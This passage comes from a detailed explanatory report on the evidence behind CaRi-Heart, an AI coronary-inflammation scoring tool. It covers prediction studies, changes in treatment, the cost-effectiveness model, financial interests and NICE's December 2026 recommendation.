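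The study used CaRi-Heart mainly for comparison with a new method. All the patients had both a CTCA and a scan without dye, which hospitals take to measure calcium in the coronary arteries. The researchers calculated FAI-Scores from the CTCA with CaRi-Heart's software, and from the other scan with a research version. They did not test CaRi-Heart Risk. In August, Caristo's chief executive had described the dye-free method as "currently in development" (Hodson, 2026, *New Data Validates FAI-Score Biomarker, Highlights Potential Non-Contrast Cardiac CT Opportunity*).

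Without dye, the inside of the artery hardly stands out from its wall, so it is harder to find where the surrounding fat begins. The scans without dye are also coarser, with slices 2 to 3 mm thick, compared with less than 1 mm for a CTCA. The research software generates artificial contrast to help locate the boundary between artery and fat. The team developed it on 6,818 other people who had both types of scan.

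The two methods predicted cardiovascular death about equally well. After adjustment for calcium, people with a CTCA score at or above the 90th percentile died of cardiovascular causes at 8.01 times the rate of those below the 25th (6.01 to 10.7). For the dye-free score, the ratio was 6.53 (4.94 to 8.64).

The most useful result for CaRi-Heart itself comes from the 8,651 people with no calcium in their arteries, who had 89 of the 536 cardiovascular deaths. Among them, each standard deviation increase in the CTCA score was associated with a 54% higher rate of cardiovascular death (hazard ratio 1.54, 1.40 to 1.70), after adjustment for age, sex, blood pressure, diabetes, cholesterol and smoking. Adjusting directly for age reduces the concern that high FAI-Scores simply identify older people.

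The absolute risks were still low. Among people with no calcium, the rate of cardiovascular death rose from 1.4 per 1,000 people a year to 4.0 in those whose dye-free score was above the 75th percentile. At that higher rate, about 3% would die of cardiovascular disease within eight years, below the 5% threshold for high risk in CaRi-Heart. The rate of MACE rose from 5.9 to 13.3 per 1,000 a year. Chan and colleagues argue that mortality in the high-scoring group is high enough to justify preventive drugs under current guidelines.

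Adding the CTCA score to the calcium score raised the AUC for cardiovascular death from 0.76 to 0.81, a bigger gain than in the 2024 study. But a calcium score alone is a weak comparison, since a doctor would also know the patient's age and risk factors. In that earlier study, QRISK3 alone had an AUC of 0.831 for cardiac death, though in a different selection of patients.

The 2026 paper does not independently confirm the 2024 one. The patients in both came from ORFAN and were scanned in overlapping years, so some people probably appear in both.

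### Results by sex, ethnicity and deprivation

In 2023 NICE asked for results in women and in people from different ethnic backgrounds, and its committee also wanted them by socioeconomic status. The published results are clearest for sex. The 2026 study included 9,289 women, and the FAI-Score predicted cardiovascular death in both sexes, in different age groups, and in people with and without the usual risk factors.

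A separate ORFAN analysis, presented at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026, covered people with none of the usual risk factors. Hall (2026), in *What CCTA-Based AI Detection of Coronary Inflammation May Reveal About Patients*, reported that high coronary inflammation was associated with a more than twelvefold higher risk of cardiovascular death in this group. Their risk is low to begin with. If it were 0.2% over some period, for example, a twelvefold increase would bring it to 2.4%.

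Evidence by ethnic group is still limited. The 3,393 people in the 2024 test included 279 Asian and 100 black patients. If black patients died at the average rate, the study would have recorded only about ten cardiac deaths among them, far too few to test calibration. The 2026 study included 2,827 Asian and 1,193 black participants, and plotted the FAI-Score's performance by ethnic group, but not the accuracy of the percentage. More than a third of its participants were recorded under "any other ethnicity", which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

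Nobody has published results for CaRi-Heart Risk broken down by deprivation. Caristo gave NICE an unpublished summary of how it performs in different demographic and socioeconomic groups. NICE's committee could consider these results, but patients and outside researchers cannot check them because NICE treated them as confidential.

### Financial interests

The 2024 paper had 41 authors, 12 of whom had ties to Caristo. Four worked for the company. Antoniades, Channon and Neubauer were founders, shareholders and directors. Another author held share options, one was a co-inventor of a patent licensed to Caristo, two who held none of these positions had received consulting fees, and one had sat on an advisory board. Charitable and public bodies, including the NHS, funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

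All 12 are also authors on the 2026 paper. In August, Caristo had announced the findings on dye-free scans as "new independent University of Oxford-led research", as Hodson reported. The university led the work, but it was not independent of Caristo, because the company's founders and staff were among the authors.

These ties matter more for the choice of what to compare and emphasise than for whether the results are correct. They do not make the results wrong, and locking the scores before linking them to deaths guards against one important kind of bias. The 2024 paper's abstract gives the hazard ratio of 29.8 but not the rise in AUC from 0.838 to 0.854, which is closer to what CaRi-Heart would add in a clinic. Outside researchers would also find it hard to try other comparisons, because the ORFAN team offers to share only aggregated data, on request to Antoniades.

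## Whether the results change treatment, prevent deaths and justify the cost (2024 to 2026)

In 2024, alongside the main ORFAN findings, Chan and colleagues published the results of the four-trust evaluation that Caristo had described to NICE. These results are the main evidence that doctors act on CaRi-Heart reports, and the published estimate of the tool's value for money depends on them.

### The evaluation in four NHS trusts

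The evaluation covered 744 people who had a CTCA in Oxford, Milton Keynes, Leicester or Wolverhampton in 2021 or 2022. Oxford AHSN, a regional body that helps the NHS adopt new technology, supported the evaluation and says it was publicly funded.

The doctors first recorded a treatment plan for each patient, using the CTCA report, the plaque visible on the scan and the QRISK3 result. This information was much closer to NHS practice than the six risk factors in the 2021 study. The researchers then gave the same doctors the CaRi-Heart report and asked how it had changed the plan.

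The doctors changed the plan for 45% of patients, or about 335 people. They started a statin for 24%, raised the dose for 13% and added other drugs for 8%, who were already on the maximum dose of a statin. NICE lists the other drugs as colchicine (8.3% of patients), aspirin (2.4%) and icosapent ethyl (0.4%), which is made from fish oil. These figures add up to more than 8%, probably because some patients had several changes. NICE noted that it does not recommend the changes made for the 8%.

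A second study, of 1,214 patients in four NHS hospitals, tested whether CaRi-Heart changed treatment only because doctors had not been following guidelines. *Cost-effectiveness of a novel AI technology to quantify coronary inflammation* (Tsiachristas, Chan and colleagues, 2024) compared CaRi-Heart with a theoretical treatment plan that followed NICE's guidelines in full. CaRi-Heart still led to more treatment for 39% of patients.

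### A smaller study in Jersey

Henry, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Coronary inflammation and AI-Risk scores from cardiovascular computed tomography*, used the same before-and-after design with 164 patients at Jersey General Hospital. Consultants recorded a plan for each patient and received the CaRi-Heart results at least 48 hours later. They then changed the plan for 54 patients (33%).

| CaRi-Heart class | Patients | Started a statin | Had a higher dose | Share with a change |
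|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 85 | 3 | 2 | 6% |
| High | 49 | 14 | 11 | 51% |
| Very high | 30 | 14 | 10 | 80% |

The consultants changed treatment for about a third of patients with no coronary disease or only non-obstructive disease, but for only two of the 17 with a narrowing of 50% or more. Henry and colleagues question whether CaRi-Heart leads to any meaningful change in this second group, though 17 patients are too few to be sure.

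These patients differed from those in an NHS chest pain clinic. All had health insurance that covered the analysis, 78% were men, and nearly half reported no chest pain.

The Jersey results also show that the class can depend heavily on the FAI-Score. CaRi-Heart places a patient in a higher class if either the percentage risk or the FAI-Score percentile is high enough. It put 79 of the 164 patients in the high or very high class, but only 22 had a CaRi-Heart Risk above 5%, so at least 57 were there because of their percentile alone. Statins may still be right for them, especially if they are young, but they have less to gain over the next eight years than the label "very high risk" suggests.

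### What a changed plan does not prove

Both studies show that doctors take CaRi-Heart seriously, but neither shows that the new treatment plans were better than the old ones. Doctors who trusted the software would have started statins for many of the people it labelled high risk even if it had assigned the risk classes at random. The argument that they were treating the right people depends on the prediction studies.

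Asking a doctor to reconsider a patient's treatment may itself lead to a change. Five of the Jersey patients started a statin or had their dose increased after a CaRi-Heart report put them in the lowest risk class. A second look at their records may explain this better than the CaRi-Heart result does. A comparison group whose doctors reviewed treatment without a CaRi-Heart report would have shown how often a review alone changes treatment.

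The doctors also knew that researchers were recording their decisions. A plan recorded in a survey doesn't show that a patient will take a statin every day for years.

In both studies, every reported change added treatment, although a more accurate score could in principle also spare some people treatment they do not need. CaRi-Heart placed 39 of the Jersey patients in a lower risk category than QRISK3 did, but none of them stopped a drug or had a dose reduced.

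### The NHS England pilot

NHS England is also funding a pilot in five trusts, which Caristo Diagnostics lists as Leicester, Milton Keynes, Oxford, Wolverhampton, and Liverpool Heart and Chest. The first four also took part in the earlier evaluation. People who have a CTCA through a rapid access chest pain clinic also have a CaRi-Heart analysis, and the clinics follow a treatment algorithm that takes the result into account. The pilot uses a newer version of the software that includes a module for measuring plaque.

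The pilot has included more than 1,600 people. According to the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, about half started a statin or had a higher dose after CaRi-Heart changed their risk category, compared with 37% in the earlier evaluation. Differences in the patients and the software may explain some of the gap, and a clinic with a set response to a high score will probably change treatment more often than doctors who decide case by case. The pilot's figure would also include people who would have had a statin anyway, unless their doctors recorded a plan before seeing the result.

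A paper from the pilot suggests that clinicians can misread the CaRi-Heart Risk percentage, which covers only cardiac deaths. *Impact of the AI-based CariHeart risk score, using cardiac CT angiography* (Sanfeliu Garces, Barnfather and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the risk of fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular events over eight years. A doctor who thought a 4% result included non-fatal heart attacks would underestimate the patient's risk.

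### Evidence on deaths and heart attacks

In its November 2025 review, NICE found no direct evidence of how CaRi-Heart testing, and the treatment changes that follow, affect patients' health. Henry and colleagues had said the same in April 2025, adding that the available guidance on how to respond to a result came from the manufacturer.

Caristo is sponsoring a 300-person American study, registered as *Study of Management Alterations Resulting From CaRi-Heart® Technology*, which had not begun recruiting by May 2026. Judging by its title, the study is about changes in treatment, and it would be far too small to detect a fall in deaths.

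The evidence is weakest for drugs that act directly on inflammation. Henry and colleagues cite trials of colchicine and the antibody canakinumab as support for anti-inflammatory treatment in people with established coronary disease, but call for trials in people selected for high coronary inflammation. No one in their study started an anti-inflammatory drug after the CaRi-Heart result, whereas doctors in the four NHS trusts gave colchicine to about 60 of 744 patients.

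The claim that CaRi-Heart prevents deaths therefore rests on linked evidence. ORFAN provides the death rates, the 744-patient evaluation provides the changes in treatment, and older trials provide the effect of statins. Tsiachristas and colleagues combined them in a cost model. All four of Caristo's founders and several of its staff were co-authors.

### How the cost model works

The model compares ordinary care after a CTCA with the same care plus CaRi-Heart. It divides patients into six groups by whether they have obstructive disease and which of the three CaRi-Heart classes they are in. The evaluation provides the share of each group who would start a statin, move to a higher dose or continue as before.

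The model then simulates each group for 30 years. Every three months, a person in the simulation can stay in the same health state or move to another. The states are no obstructive disease, obstructive disease, heart attack, stroke, heart failure, cardiac death and death from another cause. Each state has a cost to the NHS and social services, and a quality of life.

Tsiachristas and colleagues calculated the chance of moving between states from data on the 3,393 ORFAN patients. They divided the number of events by the total months of follow-up, then multiplied by three to get a three-month rate. ORFAN recorded 706 major events over roughly 310,000 months, or about 0.7% every three months. The median follow-up was 7.7 years, so most of the 30-year projection lies beyond the observed period.

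The researchers took the effect of statins from a large meta-analysis of randomised trials. They describe it as covering 170,000 people in 26 trials, but they cite a 2005 analysis of 14 trials. NICE identifies the source as a 2012 analysis of 27 trials, which gives separate results for people at different levels of risk.

The researchers assumed that patients had an LDL cholesterol of 3.7 mmol/L before treatment. A daily 40 mg dose of atorvastatin, a common statin, would lower it by 48%, or about 1.8 mmol/L. Raising the dose to 80 mg would lower it by only another 0.2 mmol/L. If each fall of 1 mmol/L prevents a fifth of events, starting the drug prevents about 33% of them and doubling the dose prevents about 4% of those that remain. Almost all the modelled benefit from statins therefore comes from the 24% of patients who start one.

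The main analysis assumes that everybody takes the treatment as prescribed. It also discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, so a QALY gained in 20 years' time counts for about half as much as one gained now.

### Results at £300, £500 and £700 a scan

For every 5,000 people who have a CTCA, the model predicts these reductions over their lifetimes:

| Event | Fewer events | Relative reduction |
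|---|---|---|
| Cardiac death | 129 | 12% |
| Heart attack | 96 | 11% |
| Heart failure | 68 | 4% |
| Stroke | 22 | 4% |

The average gain is 0.21 QALYs per person tested, or about two and a half months in full health. The researchers tried three prices.

| Price per scan | Extra cost per person | ICER (cost per QALY) |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | £293 | £1,371 |
| £500 | £493 | £2,307 |
| £700 | £693 | £3,244 |

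All three ICERs are far below the £20,000 per QALY that NICE generally regards as good value. At each price, the extra cost is £7 less than the price of the analysis, because savings from preventing heart attacks and other events offset the cost of the extra drugs.

With the gain of 0.21 QALYs in these results, CaRi-Heart could cost as much as about £4,200 a scan before its ICER (the extra cost per QALY gained) reached £20,000.

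### The claim of 7,740 deaths prevented each year

In a news article on the December 2026 recommendation, *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance*, Faisal (2026) reported that the modelling pointed to around 7,740 cardiac deaths prevented every year in England. This figure assumes that if testing 5,000 people prevents 129 cardiac deaths, testing 300,000 prevents 60 times as many.

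But the 129 deaths are spread over 30 years, so the 7,740 are too. The 7,740 are the deaths prevented over the lifetimes of the people scanned in a single year. If spread evenly, they would come to about 258 a year.

The number of deaths prevented each year would grow as newly tested patients joined those already benefiting. If the NHS tested 300,000 new people a year, it would be preventing about 2,600 cardiac deaths a year after ten years, and would reach 7,740 a year only after about 30 years. "Every year" would then be a fair description, provided that every eligible patient had the test, no one was counted twice because of a repeat scan, patients kept taking their drugs, and ordinary care did not improve in the meantime.

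Even as a long-term figure, 7,740 looks too high. If 129 deaths are 12% of the total, the model predicts about 1,075 cardiac deaths among 5,000 people without CaRi-Heart. At that rate, if 300,000 people were scanned in England each year, people who had been scanned would account for about 64,500 cardiac deaths a year after 30 years. That is slightly more than the 63,000 deaths a year that coronary artery disease now causes in the whole UK. Cardiac death is a somewhat wider category, but many people who die of heart disease have never had a CTCA. Either the model's death rates are too high for the average patient, or the 300,000 annual scans include many repeats.

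The Oxford biomedical research centre announced that CaRi-Heart "could prevent one in eight cardiac deaths" among people who have the scan. This relative figure describes the model's result accurately if readers know that it refers to a lifetime and assumes perfect adherence.

### Where the model may be too optimistic

In 2025, NICE was still unsure whether statins would work as well in the CaRi-Heart classes as in the risk groups of the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis grouped people by overall risk, whereas CaRi-Heart can put someone in its highest class on the FAI-Score alone.

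Tsiachristas and colleagues argue that statins also reduce coronary inflammation, which would make them well suited to people with high FAI-Scores. But part of their evidence is a non-randomised comparison of treated and untreated patients in CRISP-CT, which had extremely wide confidence intervals.

Ordinary care has also changed since the evaluation, which took place before NICE widened access to statins in December 2023. GPs in England prescribed a statin or ezetimibe to around 5.3 million people in 2023 to 2024, almost 900,000 more than the year before. NICE said this may raise CaRi-Heart's ICER.

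The loss could be large because starting a statin brings much more benefit than increasing the dose. Someone who would have started a statin because of CaRi-Heart in 2022 might now be taking one before the scan. The CaRi-Heart report could then lead only to a higher dose, with roughly an eighth of the effect in the calculation above.

The model has a similar problem in later years because it does not allow for changes in medication over a person's life. Many people who are not taking a statin at 55 will start one at 62 or 65, as their QRISK3 score rises with age. CaRi-Heart would bring their treatment forward by several years, but the model calculates its benefit as if they would otherwise go untreated for up to three decades.

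Poor adherence is a further weakness. Clinical experts told NICE in 2026 that people without obstructive disease do not take preventive drugs consistently after a CTCA. CaRi-Heart could improve adherence if a personal risk figure motivates patients, but the evaluation did not measure this. The 40 mg dose of atorvastatin may also be too high for many patients, since NICE's guideline refers to 20 mg for primary prevention.

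By contrast, one simplification probably makes the model underestimate the benefit of preventing a first heart attack. The model gives people who have had a heart attack the same risk of another event as everyone else in their group, although their risk is higher, so it leaves out some later events that preventing the first should also prevent.

### How far the results can fall

Tsiachristas and colleagues tested five changes to the model, all at £700 a scan.

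| Scenario | Extra cost | QALYs gained | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | £693 | 0.21 | £3,244 |
| Ordinary care follows NICE's guidelines in full | £691 | 0.22 | £3,103 |
| Very high-risk patients also take colchicine | £718 | 0.39 | £1,837 |
| Only people without obstructive disease have the test | £690 | 0.24 | £2,898 |
| Statins are half as effective | £718 | 0.11 | £6,592 |
| CaRi-Heart changes half as many risk classifications | £696 | 0.11 | £6,522 |

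*The text of the paper gives the last ICER as £5,522, but £6,522 fits the costs and QALYs.*

The researchers explain the second result by saying that doctors in the evaluation were already treating more people than the guidelines required, for example by giving statins to patients with mild plaque. The result may otherwise seem odd, since better ordinary care should leave less for CaRi-Heart to add.

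The colchicine scenario deserves less weight than the others. It assumes the drug cuts the risk of major events by a further 20% in everyone at very high risk who starts or increases a statin. The figure comes from LoDoCo2, a trial in people with chronic coronary disease, but the model also applies it to people without obstructive disease. The model applies the same reduction to cardiac deaths, although the pooled trials NICE's reviewers examined in 2023 had found no clear effect on them.

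The researchers are too confident in calling the last two scenarios highly pessimistic and unlikely to be realistic, given what NICE heard about adherence and the growth in statin use. But their broader argument is sound, because the gain in the main analysis could shrink to about a sixth of its size before the ICER reached £20,000.

The scenarios change one assumption at a time, though several could be wrong together. By a rough calculation, if statins were half as effective and CaRi-Heart changed half as many classifications, the ICER would be about £13,000. If the gain were halved again because many patients would have started a statin later anyway, the ICER would be about £27,000. At £300 a scan, the same three halvings would give about £12,000. So the price matters little unless the model greatly overstates the benefit, in which case it could be decisive.

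The paper also reports that all 1,000 runs of the model with randomly varied inputs gave ICERs well below £20,000, and that CaRi-Heart was virtually certain to be cost-effective at a threshold of about £5,000. These runs account for imprecise inputs, but not for errors in assumptions they all share, such as the assumption that medication does not change later.

A more serious gap is that the model compares CaRi-Heart only with ordinary care. It omits the alternative NICE's reviewers raised in 2023, which was to offer statins to more people without the test. In the model, treatment roughly pays for itself and the software accounts for nearly all of the extra cost, so wider use of statins might bring much of the same benefit for far less money. However, the savings may not cover the cost of treating people at low risk, some of whom would reasonably prefer not to take a daily tablet for a small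 benefit.

### The effect on the NHS budget

CaRi-Heart could be good value and still be expensive to introduce, because the NHS would pay for the analysis now and gain most of the benefit later. Tsiachristas and colleagues estimated that introducing it gradually would cost £700 a scan.

| Year | Share of scans analysed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | £2.8 million |
| 2 | 5% | £7.1 million |
| 3 | 10% | £14.2 million |
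| 4 | 15% | £22.0 million |
| 5 | 20% | £30.2 million |

The total over five years is about £76 million. The figures seem to assume around 200,000 scans a year, since analysing 20% of them at £700 each would cost £28 million. With 300,000 scans a year at the same price, analysing 20% would cost £42 million a year and analysing all of them would cost £210 million. At £300 a scan, analysing all 300,000 would cost £90 million a year.

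### Possible harms to patients

Any harm from CaRi-Heart comes from the result and what people do with it. A high result could cause anxiety, as NICE notes in its scope, in people who might otherwise have gone home reassured. The warning will be justified and useful for some, but many people with a high result will never have the event it predicts. Nobody has measured how the result affects them.

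The experts who advised NICE also said that some people may worry about how a recorded risk could affect employment, certification or insurance. These are concerns rather than documented cases. They matter most for people with a low percentage risk who are placed in a higher risk class, because an employer or insurer might see "very high risk" and not realise that it can refer to a percentile.

Unneeded treatment is likely to affect more people. If 37% of 5,000 patients started a statin or took a higher dose, as in the evaluation, 1,850 people would take extra medication. The model predicts 315 fewer events among the 5,000. Even if each prevented event would have happened to a different person, 1,535 of the 1,850 would take the extra medication, possibly for decades, without avoiding an event. This is normal for preventive drugs, and the benefits can still outweigh the drawbacks because statins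 are cheap and most people tolerate them well. But none of the model's health states represents side effects.

The balance of benefit and harm is less clear for colchicine, which some doctors in the evaluation added even though NICE did not recommend it for this purpose. Patients who took it risked side effects for a benefit that no trial had shown in people selected by CaRi-Heart.

A low result can also do harm if it leads someone at risk to decline or stop a statin. In ORFAN, a third of the cardiac deaths among people without obstructive disease occurred in the low or medium class. The Jersey doctors did not withdraw treatment after a low score, but patients who see the result may stop it themselves.

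## NICE's second evaluation and the recommendation of December 2026

On 13 November 2025 NICE announced that it would update its 2023 guidance on CaRi-Heart, because new evidence "could have a material effect on the recommendations". Caristo had submitted the ORFAN results, the Oxford cost model and an unpublished abstract on how the software performs in different groups of patients. NICE had compared this evidence with its research questions from 2023 and concluded that a committee should look at the recommendations again.

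NICE chose a full assessment for routine use, partly because CaRi-Heart had already been through an early assessment. The evaluation took 14 months from the day NICE selected the topic.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | NICE selects CaRi-Heart for a new evaluation |
| 13 November 2025 | NICE announces the update |
| 9 December 2025 | Organisations can register as stakeholders, and NICE starts recruiting experts |
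| 17 February 2026 | Workshop on the scope |
| 3 March 2026 | Final scope |
| 5 May 2026 | Deadline for submitting evidence |
| 12 August 2026 | First committee meeting (planned date) |
| 15 September to 5 October 2026 | Consultation on the draft guidance (planned dates) |
| 14 October 2026 | Second committee meeting (planned date) |
| 5 November 2026 | Resolution, when stakeholders can report errors of fact or procedure (planned date) |
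| 2 December 2026 | Final guidance |

NICE published the guidance on the day it had planned, so the earlier steps probably kept close to the timetable too.

Faisal names two large studies as the basis of the evidence, the ORFAN paper of 2024 and the JAMA Cardiology paper of 11 November 2026. The second appeared four weeks after the committee's last planned meeting, so the committee could have considered its results only if someone had sent them to NICE before publication. The outside assessors were also to disregard anything that arrived after 5 May. The case for CaRi-Heart therefore probably rested mainly on the 2024 results.

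### How Coreva Scientific planned the assessment

NICE hired Coreva Scientific, a German health economics consultancy, to review the evidence and build a new cost model. The contract was worth £99,440 before VAT, according to Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement website. NICE awarded it without a competition because its value was below the threshold that requires one. Coreva's authors declared no competing interests, so the committee's economic analysis would come from people without ties to Caristo.

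In the protocol NICE published, Coreva planned to search six research databases and three trial registers. A test search of one database in February found 294 papers, but only 14 mentioned CaRi-Heart or Caristo. Two reviewers would check each paper independently. They would assess prediction studies with PROBAST, the checklist the 2023 reviewers had used to rate the main study at high risk of bias.

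Coreva would include only studies of CaRi-Heart itself. That rule suits a decision about one product, but it would exclude some of the strongest evidence against the idea behind it. The RAPID-CTCA analysis, in which fat density added nothing to a measure of soft plaque, did not use CaRi-Heart. Coreva could widen its criteria if it found too little direct evidence. Otherwise, the committee would learn whether CaRi-Heart improves on current practice, but not whether plaque software would work equally well.

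The cost model would have two parts. The first would sort patients by their CTCA result, with or without a CaRi-Heart risk class, and estimate how their treatment would change. The second would estimate heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and deaths in each risk group over the rest of the patients' lives. The 2023 reviewers had recommended a similar design.

Coreva's plan could correct several weaknesses of the Oxford model. It allowed a person's future risk to depend on their state of health, so someone who had survived a heart attack could have a higher risk of another. Coreva would compare the model's predictions with published event rates, which would be useful because the Oxford model seems to predict too many cardiac deaths. NICE also asked for evidence on the side effects of statins and for the costs of training, interpreting the reports, GP follow-up and repeat scans.

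But the Oxford model did not compare CaRi-Heart with prescribing statins more widely without the test. This is a serious gap, and NICE did not ask Coreva to fill it.

Alongside the ICER, Coreva would report the net monetary benefit, which is the monetary value of the QALYs gained, at a chosen threshold, minus the extra cost. In the Oxford model, for example, the average gain was 0.21 QALYs, which is worth £4,200 at £20,000 per QALY. If the test adds £693 to the cost of care, the net benefit is £3,507 per person.

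### Who can have CaRi-Heart

The NIHR Biomedical Research Centre: Oxford announced that, under the new guidance, everyone who has a cardiac CT scan after chest pain can have the analysis. Faisal reported a day later that the guidance treats two groups differently:

- For adults with suspected coronary artery disease whose scan shows no obstructive disease, NICE recommends routine use.
- For those whose scan shows obstructive disease, NICE recommends use for three years while researchers collect further evidence.

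These accounts are compatible because hospitals can now use CaRi-Heart in both groups, although the recommendation for people with obstructive disease is temporary. NICE's rules for routine assessments allow a committee to recommend a product for a limited period only in exceptional cases. Faisal does not say whether the September draft already treated the two groups differently.

"Everyone" is also slightly too broad, because CaRi-Heart's UK marking covers only people aged 30 to 80. An 84-year-old with chest pain could have a CTCA but not the analysis. The software also can't analyse a few scans because their quality is too poor.

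Of the 300,000 people scanned each year, the routine recommendation covers about 243,000 and the temporary one about 57,000. Hospitals can tell the groups apart before they order the analysis, because the radiologist has already reported on the narrowing. A trust could therefore choose to buy CaRi-Heart for the first group only.

The threshold for obstructive disease determines which group people with moderate narrowing fall into. A patient with a 60% narrowing in the right coronary artery would be in the routine group under ORFAN's 70% threshold for that artery, but in the temporary group under the 2021 study's 50% threshold. In its scope, NICE defined obstructive disease only as "CAD with obstructive stenosis" (coronary artery disease with an obstructive narrowing) and gave no percentage. Faisal reports no threshold for the final guidance.

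### What had changed since 2023

The November 2025 review is the clearest public record of how far NICE thought the new evidence answered its four research questions. The committee reached its own judgement about a year later.

| Question from 2023 | New evidence | Remaining uncertainty, according to NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Do patients' outcomes improve? | A model that uses linked evidence | No direct evidence |
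| Do doctors change their decisions? | Yes, for 45% of 744 patients | The evaluation took place before NICE widened access to statins, and NICE does not recommend some of the changes |
| What does it cost the NHS? | £1,371 to £3,244 per QALY, at £300 to £700 a scan | Wider use of statins may have reduced the benefit, which would raise the ICER |
| Does it predict risk in UK patients? | Yes, including in people without obstructive disease | It appeared to overestimate risk in people with obstructive disease |

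The evidence was weakest on the first question. In the draft of its 2023 guidance, NICE had described an ideal study, in which doctors would use CaRi-Heart to choose treatment and researchers would follow the patients for long enough to see whether they had fewer cardiac events or deaths. By late 2025, NICE still had no such study.

In 2023 the committee was willing to accept linked evidence, but no study had shown that treating coronary inflammation prevents cardiac events or deaths, and none has since. The newer case for CaRi-Heart depends much less on such a study, because most of the modelled benefit comes from giving statins to people at higher risk. If the committee recommended routine use on this basis, it accepted that choosing patients better for an established drug was enough.

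NICE had also given doctors a clearer way to act on a high result. Under its guideline since December 2023, doctors should not rule out a statin just because a patient's QRISK3 result is below 10%. They can prescribe one if the patient makes an informed choice to take it or if "there is concern that risk may be underestimated", wording that NICE quoted in its review. A high CaRi-Heart result is a plausible reason for such concern. For example, a 52-year-old woman might have a QRISK3 result of 6%, no severe narrowing and a very high FAI-Score. A doctor who prescribed her a statin in early 2023 would have been doing so below the usual threshold. The guideline now supports prescribing it if she wants the drug.

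The same change also weakens the case for testing, since this woman could ask for a statin without having the analysis.

### Why obstructive disease might need more evidence

Faisal does not report the committee's reasons for the split, but the evidence that NICE already had was weaker for people with obstructive disease.

These patients have less to gain because doctors already treat them as high-risk, usually with a high-intensity statin. The December 2023 guideline also set a cholesterol target for secondary prevention, and doctors can consider adding ezetimibe even for patients who have reached it. None of this requires a CaRi-Heart result. In the Jersey study, doctors changed treatment for only two of the 17 patients with a narrowing of 50% or more.

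If someone who already takes the recommended drugs had a high score, the doctor would have few options besides colchicine. The risk estimates are also less reliable in this group, as the conflicting ORFAN results showed.

The Oxford model also points to a smaller benefit for people with obstructive disease. It gave an average gain of 0.21 QALYs if everyone had the test, and 0.24 if only people without obstructive disease had it. If a fifth of patients have obstructive disease, their average gain must be about 0.1 QALYs, though this is a rough estimate because the published figures are rounded. At £700 a scan, that gain would mean an ICER of £7,000 to £8,000, still far below £20,000. Cost alone would not explain the split unless Coreva's model was much less favourable than Oxford's.

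### What three more years could establish

The three years would end in about December 2029. Digital Health's *NICE recommends six digital technologies to support cardiac rehab* (2025) reported that NICE plans to review the data on other heart technologies it has recommended for three years, and decide on their routine use, after that period. After a similar review of CaRi-Heart, people with obstructive disease could keep or lose access to it.

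Three years is long enough to learn something about how well the software predicts cardiac death, but not to fully test an eight-year risk. In ORFAN, 8.4% of people with obstructive disease died of cardiac causes over a median of 2.7 years. If NHS hospitals analysed the scans of 10,000 such people in the first year, several hundred of them would probably die of cardiac causes by the end of the third. Researchers could then check whether people with higher scores were more likely to have died, and whether the total number of deaths was roughly what the software had predicted for that period.

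Finding out whether the test prevents deaths will be much harder. If every patient has the analysis, there will be no similar group without it for comparison. Hospitals that start at different times could provide one, particularly if the NHS chose the order at random. Without such a plan, the NHS might collect three years of data on prescribing and still not know whether the test helped patients live longer.

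The largest study under way, CARE-CCTA, will not settle this either. NICE lists this American study of about 15,000 people, which should finish in January 2028, in time for a review. It examines whether CaRi-Heart changes doctors' decisions, which the British evaluations have already covered in smaller groups. American doctors work under different guidelines, and the US version of the software gives a different risk estimate.

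### The price

Faisal gives neither the price nor the ICER that the committee used. The only public figures are still the three prices in the Oxford model. The actual price may stay secret, because Coreva's protocol lets companies submit commercial information in confidence. Coreva would then replace the confidential values with dummy ones in any shared copy of its model.

The split would make a large difference to the cost of a full rollout:

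| Price per scan | 243,000 people without obstructive disease | 57,000 people with obstructive disease |
|---|---|---|
| £300 | £73 million a year | £17 million a year |
| £500 | £122 million a year | £29 million a year |
| £700 | £170 million a year | £40 million a year |

*These figures cover the analysis only, and assume that every eligible person has it.*

About four-fifths of the spending would be on people without obstructive disease. Uptake will probably be far lower at first, as the Oxford budget estimate assumed.

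### What hospitals have to do

The recommendation allows hospitals to use CaRi-Heart but does not force them to buy it, because HealthTech guidance carries no funding requirement. Faisal describes the routine use as "NHS-funded", which is accurate only in that the NHS may pay for it.

Unless the government or NHS England creates a national scheme, trusts outside the NHS England pilot will have to pay from their own budgets or agree funding with their local NHS commissioners, the bodies that buy hospital care. Faisal reports that there is no timetable for individual trusts.

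HeartFlow, the software that estimates blood flow from a CTCA, received this kind of national support about four years after NICE first calculated its savings. NHS England selected it for the MedTech Funding Mandate, a scheme to bring new devices to patients faster, according to Imaging Technology News (2021). HeartFlow's financial case was simpler because NICE estimated in 2021 that it saved £391 per patient, whereas CaRi-Heart adds to costs in the Oxford model at every price tested.

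Hospitals need no new scanner for CaRi-Heart, but people can benefit only where they can get a CTCA, and NICE warned that some services have too few scanners or too little capacity. Hospitals also need a secure way to send images to Caristo and receive the reports, and rules on who may see the data. In its 2023 guidance on CaRi-Heart, NICE had already reminded providers to have systems for authorising and monitoring new devices.

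The main new work for clinicians comes after the report. In ORFAN, the software classed 39% of people without obstructive disease as high or very high risk. If the same share held nationally, about 94,000 people a year would get such a result, many of whom would previously have been reassured. A 15-minute conversation with each would take about 23,500 hours of clinicians' time a year, not counting any blood tests or repeat prescriptions. The true number may be lower, because the ORFAN patients had a higher risk than most people who have the scan.

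Some of that work would fall to GPs. The report can take up to 48 hours, so many patients will have left the hospital before it arrives. Someone has to read it, contact the patient, discuss treatment and arrange follow-up. If the hospital simply sends the report to the GP, the patient may wait for weeks or never hear about it. Clinical experts and the company told NICE that staff need minimal training to adopt CaRi-Heart, but NICE still listed training in interpreting and using the reports as a possible barrier.

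Doctors also need an agreed response to each result. In March 2026 NICE said that there were no established guidelines for this, and suggested that hospitals might need local protocols. Until there is a national protocol, two patients with the same score could receive different treatment depending on where they live.

NICE also expected some patients to ask for another CT scan to see whether their inflammation had fallen. The FAI can fall with treatment, but a repeat scan may have no medical justification, and it would add to the patient's radiation dose and to demand for scanners.

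### Responses, licensing and screening

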